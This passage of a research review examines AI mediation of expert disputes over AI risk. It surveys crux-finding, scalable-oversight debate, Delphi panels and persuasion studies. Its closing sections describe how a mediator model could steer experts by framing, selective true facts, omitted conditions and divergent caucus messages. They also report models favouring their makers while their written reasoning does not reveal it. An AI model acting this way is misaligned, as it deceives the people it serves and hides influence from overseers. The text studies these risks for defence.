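The Metaculus comparison puts the predicting model at some disadvantage, because it saw only the question while each rollout had searched the web. Basketball is a better test because the model read every scouting report used in the rollouts. But each rollout read only one of the three reports on each team, and the reports sometimes contradicted each other. Two gave Iowa State's record as 27 wins and 7 losses, and the third gave 26 and 6. Some of the cruxes may therefore reflect what each rollout had read rather than how it reasoned. A mediator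 would still want to find such cruxes, since experts who have read different things can exchange sources.

Reber and colleagues conclude that high-stakes decisions require many rollouts. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they used the cruxes from many rollouts as the standard for judging the other methods. They counted every crux equally, so missing one that would have reversed a forecast mattered no more than missing a trivial one. They used a language model to match cruxes and did not check the matches against human judgments. They also acknowledge that they mostly used small models and did not test whether the cruxes help people make better decisions. The direction of the result seems solid, since the predicted cruxes also fell short with three other models. Its size is uncertain, because the gap between the overlap and the shuffled figure changed by about ten points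 when they repeated the Metaculus predictions.

### Letting people's answers reveal the disagreement

Asking directly also worked poorly in a study of conversations that end in false agreement. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before a project. The engineer agrees and studies the modern version of the software, but the manager meant an old one, and nothing in the conversation shows that they disagree.

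The researchers created 300 test conversations with hidden disagreements of this kind. Each of nine models was tested both on listing the disagreements it suspected and on writing multiple-choice questions, which each participant then answered separately. Different answers to the same question revealed a disagreement. A score of 100% would mean the model found every planted disagreement and raised no false alarms. GPT-5.4 scored 32.2% when it listed disagreements and 49.5% when it wrote questions, and the other eight models also did better with questions.

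Another language model played the participants in those conversations, which makes the result less convincing. But Liu and colleagues also tried the method in 18 real meetings with 43 people. A small model trained for the task found an average of 2.9 disagreements per meeting that participants confirmed they had not voiced. The same approach could help when AI experts use a term like "catastrophe" or "loss of control" without noticing they define it differently.

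### Two models looking for a crux together

Language models can also replace the people in a dispute. AI safety researchers have long been interested in debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. They hope debate will let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One danger is that the more persuasive model wins even when it is wrong.

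*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative partly based on double crux. Two models first answer a question separately. Each then reads the other's reasoning, lists every point on which they conflict and judges which of them has the stronger argument. It can keep its own answer or adopt the other's. The exchange continues until the models agree, for up to five turns. A weaker model then reads their final positions and chooses an answer.

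The researchers used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which the two models had disagreed and one had been right. The table shows how often the final answer was correct, averaged over three sets of questions and two weak judges.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
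| Judge reads two separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Collaborative search for the crux | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| More accurate model of the pair, alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate by 12.9 percentage points, but debate was a weak baseline, since judges did better with two separately written arguments than with a debate. Always trusting the more accurate model in each pair would have worked slightly better than collaboration. Results also varied by pair. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking gained from working together, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 together did worse than Claude alone.

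These models converged far more readily than experts on AI risk do. Both pairs reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and one of the weak judges accepted 605 of their 607 agreed answers. Since only about 62% of the final answers were correct, the models must have ended up agreeing on a wrong answer in roughly a third of cases. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". On the hardest set of questions, exactly one of GPT-4o and Claude started with the right answer, and it was Claude 64% of the time. After they collaborated, the judges chose the right answer only 38% of the time.

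Collaboration beat debate by about 6 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 with stronger ones. Experts who can follow the arguments themselves may therefore gain less from having two models settle a question for them.

The experiment doesn't show how much the search for a crux contributed. Unlike the debaters, the collaborating models could change their answers, and this alone might explain the difference. The models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, and every question had a known answer, unlike the probability of a catastrophe by 2100. Still, the cases where models agreed on a wrong answer are a good reason for an AI mediator to keep each expert's original estimate and reasoning on record, as a Delphi study does.

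### How a mediator could look for cruxes

These tests suggest that a mediator should contrast many actual arguments instead of asking a model what the crux is. It could ask each expert to write down an estimate and their reasons, then have a model compare these answers in pairs, with one from each side. A group the size of the 2023 study's would have 121 such pairs. The 36 comparisons for a basketball game cost an estimated 6 to 8 cents, so 121 comparisons would cost less than $30 even if each involved a hundred times as much text.

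Human experts differ in more ways than repeated answers from one model do, so the method may not work as well on their arguments and would probably produce a longer, messier list of cruxes. The mediator would have to merge the duplicates and turn each remaining crux into a precise question with a deadline.

The mediator would then need to check that the answers matter. A model comparing arguments from the 2023 study could easily have named mandatory government testing of AI systems as a crux, because the two sides' forecasts of it were so far apart, but the answer would not have changed their estimates of the risk. The mediator should therefore ask each expert privately how likely each answer is and how that answer would change their view, as the 2023 study did. The replies would show which questions are informative and which could narrow the gap, although some of the 2023 replies proved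 unstable.

Comparing texts will also miss any crux that nobody wrote down. An expert who distrusts all long-range forecasts may never say so in an argument about AI, so a mediator would have to talk to that expert to find out.

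## Language models in disputes between real experts

Researchers have seldom used language models to mediate between experts who really disagree. The closest case comes from psychology, where models helped two opposing camps design experiments, and the camps' confidence converged after they saw the results. Other researchers have used models to run Delphi rounds, draw argument maps and argue with forecasters, but few measured whether anyone became more accurate. There is little sign that anyone has run a controlled test of an AI mediator between experts on AI risk.

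### A dispute about counting faces

People tend to overestimate the share of the smaller group in a display of mixed faces, just as they overestimate the share of blue marbles when most are red. In 2022, Rasha Kardosh and colleagues reported that social knowledge adds to this effect. They showed White Americans displays in which the smaller group, either Black or White, made up a quarter of the faces. Participants overestimated the smaller group by more when it was Black, which the researchers attributed to Black people being a minority in American society. In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) still hold that minorities stand out in perception and memory.

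In *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) offered a simpler explanation, that the darker faces were easier to see because the displays had a white background. They repeated the experiment with 199 people on white and black backgrounds, and the effect depended on the background. Then they replaced the faces with light and dark gray discs, which carry no social information, and got the same pattern with another 195 people.

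Mellers and colleagues brought the two camps together in an adversarial collaboration. Language models extracted and organized the camps' competing claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments to test them. The human collaborators refined the drafts into two experiments and preregistered them. Members of both camps signed the resulting paper, which appeared in June 2026.

The experiments varied which group was the minority in the display and which was the minority where the participants lived. If brightness explained everything, the same faces would attract the larger overestimate in every community, but if social knowledge matters, the larger overestimate should depend on the participants' community. Participants overestimated the share of minorities in general, and did so more when the minority in the display was also a minority in their own community. This supports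 Kardosh's side on the disputed point, though brightness may still have some effect.

### What the models added

The camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged when they saw the results, so the data probably explain most of the change. Suppose one psychologist gives a hypothesis an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and both agree that a certain result is nine times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If they see that result, the first should move to 97% and the second to 69%. The gap would fall from 60 percentage points to 28 regardless of who designed the experiment.

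The models may have helped the camps agree on a test, which is often the hard part. But Mellers and colleagues say they did not compare their method with traditional adversarial collaboration or any other way of resolving disputes. The camps might have found the same design without help, since Gayet's team had already varied the displays and varying the participants was a natural next step. Researchers could learn more in a future study by recording each camp's confidence three times: at the start, after reading the models' account of the dispute, and after seeing the data. Only a change between the first two measurements could come from the models' account.

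Mellers and colleagues also suggest that a model can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. Its impartiality depends on who controls it. Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) criticizes adversarial collaborations for often ending with a call for more research, and proposes using AI to declare a winner. But a researcher who chooses the model and writes its instructions can influence the verdict, even by accident, so both camps should approve the model and the instructions before it reads anything.

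The collaboration also settled only part of a larger argument. Kardosh and Sklar are in a separate dispute with researchers who think people overestimate the size of minorities because they are unsure of the numbers and adjust their answers toward what they expect. Users who resolve one crux with a model's help may still disagree about others.

### Delphi studies with models as facilitators

In a Delphi study, a model can take over some of the facilitator's work. Nello, Tedone and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*. They randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two panels, which rated the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines. A statement passed if at least 75% of the panel agreed with it. People rewrote the failed statements for one panel. For the other, language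 models read the panelists' comments, searched a library of supporting documents and drafted the revisions, which two people then checked.

| | Human revision | AI-assisted revision |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that passed in round 1 | 20 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Failed statements that passed after revision | 6 of 8 (75%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Statements that had passed by the end | 26 of 28 | 24 of 28 |

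The AI-assisted panel's pass rate rose by 39 percentage points and the other panel's by 21, but the AI-assisted panel was more critical from the start and so had more failed statements to revise. The two methods did equally well when measured by the share of failed statements that later passed. Neither panel voted again on unrevised statements, so some of the failed statements might have passed a second vote without revision. The researchers also did not measure how much time the models saved.

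The outcome here is agreement on a text, and panelists may approve a reworded statement without changing their minds. The human reviewers who edited the AI's drafts deleted three sentences that began with "However" because they thought them unnecessary. In a statement about AI risk, a sentence like that might contain the condition on which a sceptic's agreement depends.

*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a larger role. The model first tried to reproduce the conclusions of six published expert consensus documents, mostly on medical topics, and matched 95% of those conclusions. The researchers told it to use only evidence from before each document, but it may still have drawn on answers it learned in training. Its answers then leaned the same way as those of six clinicians on 19 of 20 items about insomnia, though its reasons didn't draw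 on practical experience as theirs did.

In the last phase, panels of six senior experts answered long questionnaires about physical training and reached consensus on more than 90% of the items. Each expert answered only once, so this phase did not test whether people converge. The researchers counted differing ratings as "conditional consensus" when the experts' reasons showed that the answers applied under different conditions. That category could be useful for AI risk, because an expert who puts the risk at 30% without regulation may not disagree with one who puts it at 3% with strict regulation. But a single facilitator decided which ratings were compatible, and a facilitator who wants agreement could find it too easily.

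### Delphi studies with models as the panel

*How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026) repeated a Delphi study on the future of AI in pathology, using language models in place of the experts. The original 24 experts had reached consensus on 141 of 180 questions. Three language models available in 2024 each answered every question five times, and all three reached consensus more often than the experts.

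This evidence is weaker than it sounds because each "panel" was one model answering repeatedly. At the lowest randomness setting, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so consensus is almost guaranteed. The questions also concern 2030, so nobody yet knows whether the models or the experts were more accurate.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini with assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. A role can change which considerations a model mentions, but the copies still share one model's knowledge and mistakes, so agreement among them is not equivalent to agreement among 50 people.

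The evidence is better for a system called DeLLMphi, because its designers tested it on questions with known answers. Several models make forecasts after seeing different examples of superforecasters' work, and another model mediates between them over several rounds. Nello and colleagues report that the system closed about a quarter of the accuracy gap between the public and superforecasters. This shows that mediation between models can be part of an accurate forecasting system, but models have no reputations to protect and may revise their forecasts more readily than people.

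In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda studied decisions about early breast cancer. The models' answers matched the experts' most where the experts already agreed with each other, which is where a panel needs the least help. The researchers suggest using a model's answer to prompt discussion instead of giving the model a vote. The same approach would suit disputes about AI risk, where a model's vote would mostly add weight to whatever view its training had given it.

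### Maps drawn by models

Models can also map the arguments experts have already made. For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to analyze interviews about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. The models broke 1,943 conclusions into the premises behind them and labeled each premise as a fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value judgment.

About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker did not state. Speakers almost always stated their facts and forecasts but left about 40% of their definitions and value judgments unstated. A mediator who compares only what experts have written will therefore miss many disputes about definitions and values.

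The models compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that 82% contradicted each other. Only 37% of the pairs about AI's effect on jobs were contradictory, so many optimists and pessimists about jobs could both be right. In one comparison, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do, but they disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

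Koçak and colleagues argue that their method recovers much of the map of disagreements that the 2023 adversarial collaboration took months to build. The method works without the experts' cooperation, which is also its main weakness. Two people checked the extracted reasoning for a sample of 30 speakers, but LeCun might still reject a premise that the models attributed to him. The thousands of pairs are also drawn from the same 193 conclusions, so they are not thousands of independent disagreements. The map is best treated as a draft for the experts to correct.

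*Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that uses AI agents to map arguments. A person writes an answer in ordinary prose while one agent asks about gaps and assumptions and another maps the argument. The person revises until satisfied. A third agent then adds the argument to a shared map, merging similar claims and linking each one to the original text. This could greatly reduce the labor that stalled earlier maps of AI risk, but the paper leaves evaluation to future work. Merging needs particular care, because a sceptic and a worried expert might both accept that "AI could escape human control" but disagree about the similar claim that "AI will probably escape human control".

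A mediator should also be slow to drop arguments that a model rates as weak. Anthropic collected ratings of 1,461 arguments on philosophical and other conceptual topics, including AI risk. On arguments that more than one person rated, the human raters agreed with each other more than with the models. One researcher rated nearly all the arguments, so the results depend heavily on that person's judgment. Still, the results are a reason to let the experts decide which arguments matter.

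### Conversations with models

The Double Crux Bot, released in 2024, was an early attempt to automate the mediator's role. Two people started a session on Slack or Discord, and a model from the GPT family helped them look for a double crux. In its developers' example, two colleagues disagree about whether their organization needs a code of conduct. One thinks a badly enforced code would do harm, and the other thinks a code improves the culture even if nobody enforces it. The crux may be whether a code needs enforcement to work.

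The developers asked users for feedback, but there is little sign that anyone measured whether the bot found real cruxes or changed users' estimates. They stopped hosting it in May 2025 and no longer maintain it, though the code is still public. The shutdown doesn't show that the method fails, because the bot ran on much weaker models than those of late 2026 and both people had to agree to use it in the middle of an argument.

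There is better evidence on models that simply disagree with people. In *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions*, 807 adults made 4,564 predictions over two experiments. They estimated how likely an event was, explained their reasoning to a model that either supported or criticized it, and then made a final prediction. Among people whose first prediction was wrong, those who talked with the critical model ended up more accurate than those who talked with the supportive one. But people who started out accurate became less accurate after talking to a model.

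Part of that second result may be due to chance, because an accurate prediction has more room to get worse than to improve, but it still matters for a mediator. Suppose criticism cuts a mistaken forecaster's error by 6 points and raises an accurate forecaster's error by 4. Criticizing all forecasters then lowers the average error only if more than 40% of them start out mistaken. In a dispute about the year 2100, nobody knows which side is mistaken, so a model that challenges both sides equally might help one and mislead the other.

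Other results are mixed. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, found that model assistants can improve people's forecasts. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles of models in human decisions, cites an experiment in which a model acted as devil's advocate in a group. The model had little effect on how well the group used advice from another AI system. An expert on AI risk has probably heard most of the standard objections, so a mediator might help more by finding one that the expert has not answered.

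### Why AI risk is a harder case

The psychologists could find results that one theory allowed and another ruled out. Kardosh and Sklar give an example from their other dispute. When 45% of the faces in a display were Black, participants' average estimate of that share was above 50%. According to their opponents' theory, people adjust their answers toward an expected share below 50%, which can't push an estimate above 50%. Neither side in the AI dispute has a theory that rules out much of what people might observe by 2030.

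Even a striking result may therefore be weak evidence. Suppose an AI system sabotages its overseers in a realistic test, and both sides agree that this is 1.5 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. A worried expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% should move to 27%, and a sceptic at 2% should move to 3%. The gap between them would grow from 18 percentage points to 24.

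*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) shows what fully automated adversarial collaboration would need. In its simulation, language-model agents represent rival theories and propose experiments on which the theories' predictions differ. The system then picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain, the same idea as value of information. This works because each theory comes with a program that predicts the results, but no such programs exist for rival views of AI risk. The researchers also generated the data from a known model, so they could check whether the procedure identified it.

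Disputes about AI risk are also harder to settle because the predicted events may be decades away. An experiment on faces takes weeks and can be repeated, while a catastrophe by 2100 can happen only once. Definitions are harder to agree on too. Anyone can count the faces in a display, but two experts who watch an AI system ignore a shutdown command may disagree about whether it resisted or misunderstood. They should agree on how to score some example transcripts before the test begins.

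Some disputed questions could still be tested within a year or two:

- **How much AI speeds up AI research.** A developer could randomly assign comparable research projects to teams with its newest models or with models a year older, and measure how long each project takes to reach a result that outside judges accept.
- **Whether outside controls keep working as AI improves.** Researchers could have successively stronger models attempt sabotage under the same monitoring system, and see how quickly the detection rate falls. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree about this.
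- **Whether people can find and remove unwanted goals.** One team could train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and another team, without knowing the goal, could try to detect it and train it away.
- **How quickly organizations let AI act alone.** Experts could forecast what share of hospitals or banks will let AI make specified decisions without human approval, and an annual survey could supply the answer.

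None of these would settle the dispute. A sceptic could accept that controls fail against today's strongest models and still expect people to develop better controls. The experts should therefore state in advance how each result would change their estimates.

Experts can still produce something useful when no experiment can settle their dispute. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) provides a template for disputes about theory, in which a project is complete when it achieves at least one outcome from an agreed list. The opponents publish those outcomes. For AI risk, one outcome could be a list of cruxes that both sides accept, with each expert's estimates.

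### A proposed procedure for AI risk

The steps below combine methods that researchers have tested separately. They are a proposal, and nobody knows whether they would work together.

1. **Private estimates.** The experts agree on a definition of catastrophe, a period and any conditions, such as whether governments regulate AI. Each then privately gives an estimate and writes down the reasons for it.
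2. **Approved restatements.** The model talks with each expert alone, asks about unstated definitions and values, and restates the expert's view. The expert corrects the restatement until it is right. Each expert then reads an opponent's approved restatement and explains that view in their own words, without help from the model, and the opponent says what is missing.
3. **Candidate cruxes.** The model compares approved restatements in pairs, one from each side, and lists the questions on which they conflict. Experts can add questions and reject misreadings. The model turns the rest into precise questions with deadlines.
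4. **Conditional forecasts.** Each expert privately says how likely a "yes" is and what their estimate of the risk would be after a "yes" and after a "no". The model checks that the two later estimates average out to the present one, and asks the expert to reconsider if they don't. A week later, it repeats a few questions to see whether the answers are stable.
5. **Ranking.** A simple program, not the model's judgment, ranks the questions by value of discrimination.
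6. **Discussion and a second estimate.** The experts discuss the top few questions and share evidence. Each then privately makes a second estimate and explains any change. The organizers publish both sets of estimates.

The model never gives its own estimate. The ranking in the fifth step could work as follows for a worried expert at 20% and a sceptic at 2%. The figures are invented, and the gaps are in percentage points.

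| Possible event by 2030 | Worried expert: chance of yes; risk if yes / if no | Sceptic: chance of yes; risk if yes / if no | Gap after yes / after no | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments require safety tests | 80%; 20% / 20% | 10%; 2% / 2% | 18 / 18 | 18 |
| An AI system deceives its developers for months | 50%; 30% / 10% | 50%; 3.5% / 0.5% | 26.5 / 9.5 | 18 |
| Monitors catch nearly all sabotage by the strongest models | 30%; 6% / 26% | 80%; 1% / 6% | 5 / 20 | 11.5 |

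Neither expert's estimate depends on safety tests, and the two agree on how likely the deception is. Only the question about monitoring should narrow the gap, from 18 points to about 11.5. (This uses a 57% chance of a yes, which comes from averaging the two experts' odds geometrically.)

The experts might not have to wait until 2030 for this narrowing. If discussion led both to put the chance of effective monitoring at 57%, the worried expert's estimate would fall to 14.7% and the sceptic's would rise to 3.2%, a gap of 11.5 points. So the ranking also shows which conversations could narrow the gap most. It doesn't show that 57% is right, and the experts might agree on it only because they are tired of arguing.

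Ranking questions by value of discrimination puts the one about deception near the bottom, even though the worried expert would learn about as much from it (0.047 bits) as from the one about monitoring (0.045 bits). Organizers who care most about accuracy should also rank the questions by value of information, and use that second list to decide which research to fund.

### A randomized trial

To find out whether an AI mediator helps, researchers could pair each sceptic with a worried expert and randomly assign the pairs to an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. All the pairs would read the same material, discuss the question by text for the same length of time, and make private estimates before and after the discussion. Both kinds of mediator would follow the six steps, because otherwise a good result for the AI might only show that the steps are useful.

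The trial should measure the four possible outcomes separately.

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Convergence | Change in the gap between the pair's private estimates, immediately and six months later |
| Mutual understanding | How accurately each expert predicts the other's answers to new questions |
| Agreement on a text | Whether both endorse a policy statement and apply it the same way to specific cases |
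| Accuracy | Error on related forecasting questions that resolve within a year |

The short-run questions could reveal whether a mediator brings experts closer to agreement by making them less accurate, but they can't show whether anyone's estimate for 2100 improved. The researchers should name one main outcome in advance. Mutual understanding is a good choice, because experts are more likely to learn each other's views in a few weeks than to give up their own. The researchers should also follow up with everyone who drops out, since a pair that quits in anger would otherwise be missing from the results.

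The 2023 study had 22 participants, which would make 11 pairs, with three or four in each arm of the trial. A trial needs about 15.7/d² pairs in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two arms at the usual 5% significance level. With four pairs per arm, d would have to be about 2, which means that about 98% of pairs in the better arm would do better than the average pair in the other. No form of mediation is likely to have so large an effect.

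Detecting a moderate difference of half a standard deviation would require 63 pairs per arm, or 378 people in all. Adjusting for each pair's starting score can reduce this number. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment removes about half of the variation in final scores, and 32 pairs per arm, or 192 people, would be enough. That is slightly more than took part in the 2022 tournament. The trial would need more people to compare all three arms with each other and correct for the extra tests.

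Trials of this size with busy researchers are possible. For *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that checked whether published social science results could be reproduced. Some teams worked without AI, some had an AI assistant, and in others the AI led the work. The assisted teams did better than the AI-led teams but no better than those without AI. If enough experts volunteered, a trial of mediators could add a fourth arm in which a human mediator runs the conversation and a model only drafts the restatements and compares the arguments.

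## How an AI mediator could manipulate the experts

The procedure proposed for AI risk bars the model from giving its own estimate, but the model would still restate each expert's view, pick out the conflicts and word the questions. In each task, it could push the experts toward one side without saying anything false. Models can change ordinary people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders can, and some models favor the companies that built them. It is unknown how far they could move experts on AI risk.

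### Tilting a dispute with true statements

Suppose an expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and six findings bear on it. Three double the odds of catastrophe and three halve them, so an expert who hears all six should stay at 5%. If the mediator mentions only the three alarming findings, the expert would move to about 30%. If it mentions only the three reassuring ones, the expert would move to about 0.7%. An expert who suspects the mediator of being selective can give its findings less weight, but still can't know which ones it omitted.

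A mediator could also influence the experts through its choice of questions. Asking what would happen if an AI system copied itself out of a laboratory makes people imagine a disaster, while asking how often people have wrongly predicted disaster from a new technology makes them think of false alarms. The list of rare events similarly made the public's estimates of extinction risk fall sharply.

An AI mediator can mislead experts by leaving a condition out of a summary. A sceptic might write that AI could escape human control, but only if companies removed most of their safeguards. If the mediator reports only that the sceptic accepts that AI could escape human control, the summary is true, but it makes the sceptic seem more convinced of the risk than they are.

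*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that most of the models it tested covered speakers less well if they spoke later in a debate. A mediator that always reads the worried expert's statement first may therefore underrepresent the sceptic in its summary. Summarizing the debate in stages changed this pattern, and a mediator could also randomize the order of the statements.

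The mediator can also decide which crux gets the most time. If the experts spend an hour on whether AI systems will deceive their developers and five minutes on whether monitoring would catch the deception, both will probably end up more worried than if the times were swapped.

A mediator could manipulate experts most easily in caucuses, because neither expert hears what it tells the other. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5%. A mediator could tell an expert who puts the risk at 20% that half of the researchers answered 5% or less, and tell an expert who puts it at 2% that half answered 5% or more. Both statements are true, and they could make the estimates converge without either expert hearing a new argument about AI.

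A mediator can bias a discussion unintentionally. In a study by Parisi and colleagues, AI facilitators shifted money between charities without being instructed to, and their effects were larger for charities whose share people disagreed about more. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions, so experts' satisfaction with a mediator is poor evidence that it is neutral.

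### How persuasive models are

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions online with another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64% of the time. Without it, GPT-4 did about as well as a human. On the topics where people held the strongest opinions, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage even with the personal information.

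Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Personalization added less than one point to the shift in opinion on a 100-point scale. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence raised the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6. Extra training for persuasiveness also increased the shift.

As the models became more persuasive, they tended to become less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to provide information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive setups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

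The two studies had different results on personalization, and the second is probably more reliable because it was much larger. But even its unpersonalized models could respond to what people wrote during the chat, so knowing an expert's reasons could still help a persuader.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent experiments that measured how far models and skilled human persuaders each moved people's views on UK policies, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

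| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The persuasive effect faded from 12.9 points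 just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

Models can also mislead people with mostly true statements. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. People rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and more collaborative. In another experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate information. When told to argue for a theory, it raised belief by only 4.6 points, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, it seems to have relied on suggestive facts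 taken out of context.

None of these studies tried to persuade experts about their own field, and studies that do are hard to find. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that results vary widely between studies, perhaps because they differ in topic and in how interactive the exchange was, so the figures for the public may not apply to experts.

The effects on experts may be smaller. At the Harvard event on AI risk, people who already knew the arguments well hardly changed their views. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the models' advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Costello and colleagues also found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

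But nobody is an expert on everything relevant to AI risk. A computer scientist who would catch a false claim about how developers train models might miss one about the extinction of large mammals or the economics of automation. A mediator might also talk with an expert for weeks, while the median conversation in the 2026 experiments on attitudes lasted about 14 minutes. Small shifts also matter more here, since a sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 1.1% has raised their estimate elevenfold.

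### Correcting false beliefs with facts

Persuasion by a model can make people's beliefs more accurate. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 American adults that tested why conversations with AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect persisted when people knew that the model would try to change their minds, when the model was told to inform people instead of persuading them, and when the model sent a single tailored message instead of conversing. The effect shrank substantially only when the model had to argue without facts or evidence.

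*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that AI conversations also worked for recent events, lowering belief by about 7 points in conspiracy theories about the first attempt on Donald Trump's life or the killing of Charlie Kirk. The conversations lowered belief more than a fixed list of information did, perhaps because the model could answer each person's own reasons.

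This is the best argument for letting a mediator supply facts. Experts on AI risk sometimes misremember what a paper found or what the other side predicted, and a model could correct them. But most of the conspiracy theories in these experiments were false, so the researchers knew which changes in belief were improvements. Nobody knows whether a sceptic who moves from 1% to 5% has become more accurate. The experiments also suggest that warning experts about a mediator's bias would do little to protect them, because people who knew the model's aim still changed their minds.

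### Models built by parties to the dispute

The companies that make the leading models have a stake in how people judge AI risk. Low estimates weaken the case for regulating these companies, while high estimates can make their products sound powerful and their safety work sound valuable. A mediator built on one of their models could favor either low or high estimates.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models favor the company that made them by having 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favorable to their own company than to the others. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this for Google, Meta or Alibaba. The largest effect was xAI's, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 means a model always excuses its own company and always condemns the rest. A bias of that size is hard to see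 in a single conversation, but it could affect how a mediator describes a company's safety record.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecast more directly relevant to the dispute. Models read a tweet arguing that language models will not lead to AGI, then estimated how likely it was that any company would reach AGI that way. The tweet tagged one AI company, which should have made no difference, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when that company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Claude's written reasoning mostly did not disclose the influence.

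A model's moral preferences can also distort its numerical estimates. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. An unbiased model would answer on that side half the time. The most biased models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so about 90% of the time, compared with about 58% for GPT-5.6. Claude models often stated in their reasoning that they were ignoring the donation. A model trained to treat caution about AI as morally good might bias its account of the evidence in the same way. The task is artificial, though, and the results don't rank the models fairly because the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude first.

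Models may also overrate AI itself. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) asked 11 models to estimate salaries from job details. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimates by about 10%, although the real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than matched jobs. A mediator with this bias might overstate how quickly AI will spread through the economy, which would help the more worried experts in arguments about timelines. Overstating AI's benefits, however, could help the less worried experts in arguments about regulation.

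Models' own estimates of the risk are already closer to the concerned group's than to the sceptics', at least by ratio. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports a median of 10%, which is half the concerned group's final median in the 2023 adversarial collaboration and about 80 times the sceptics'. Estimates rose with the model's price, from about 7% for a typical cheap model to 13% for a typical expensive one. Models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers, so a mediator might give that route more attention than deliberate misuse, for example.

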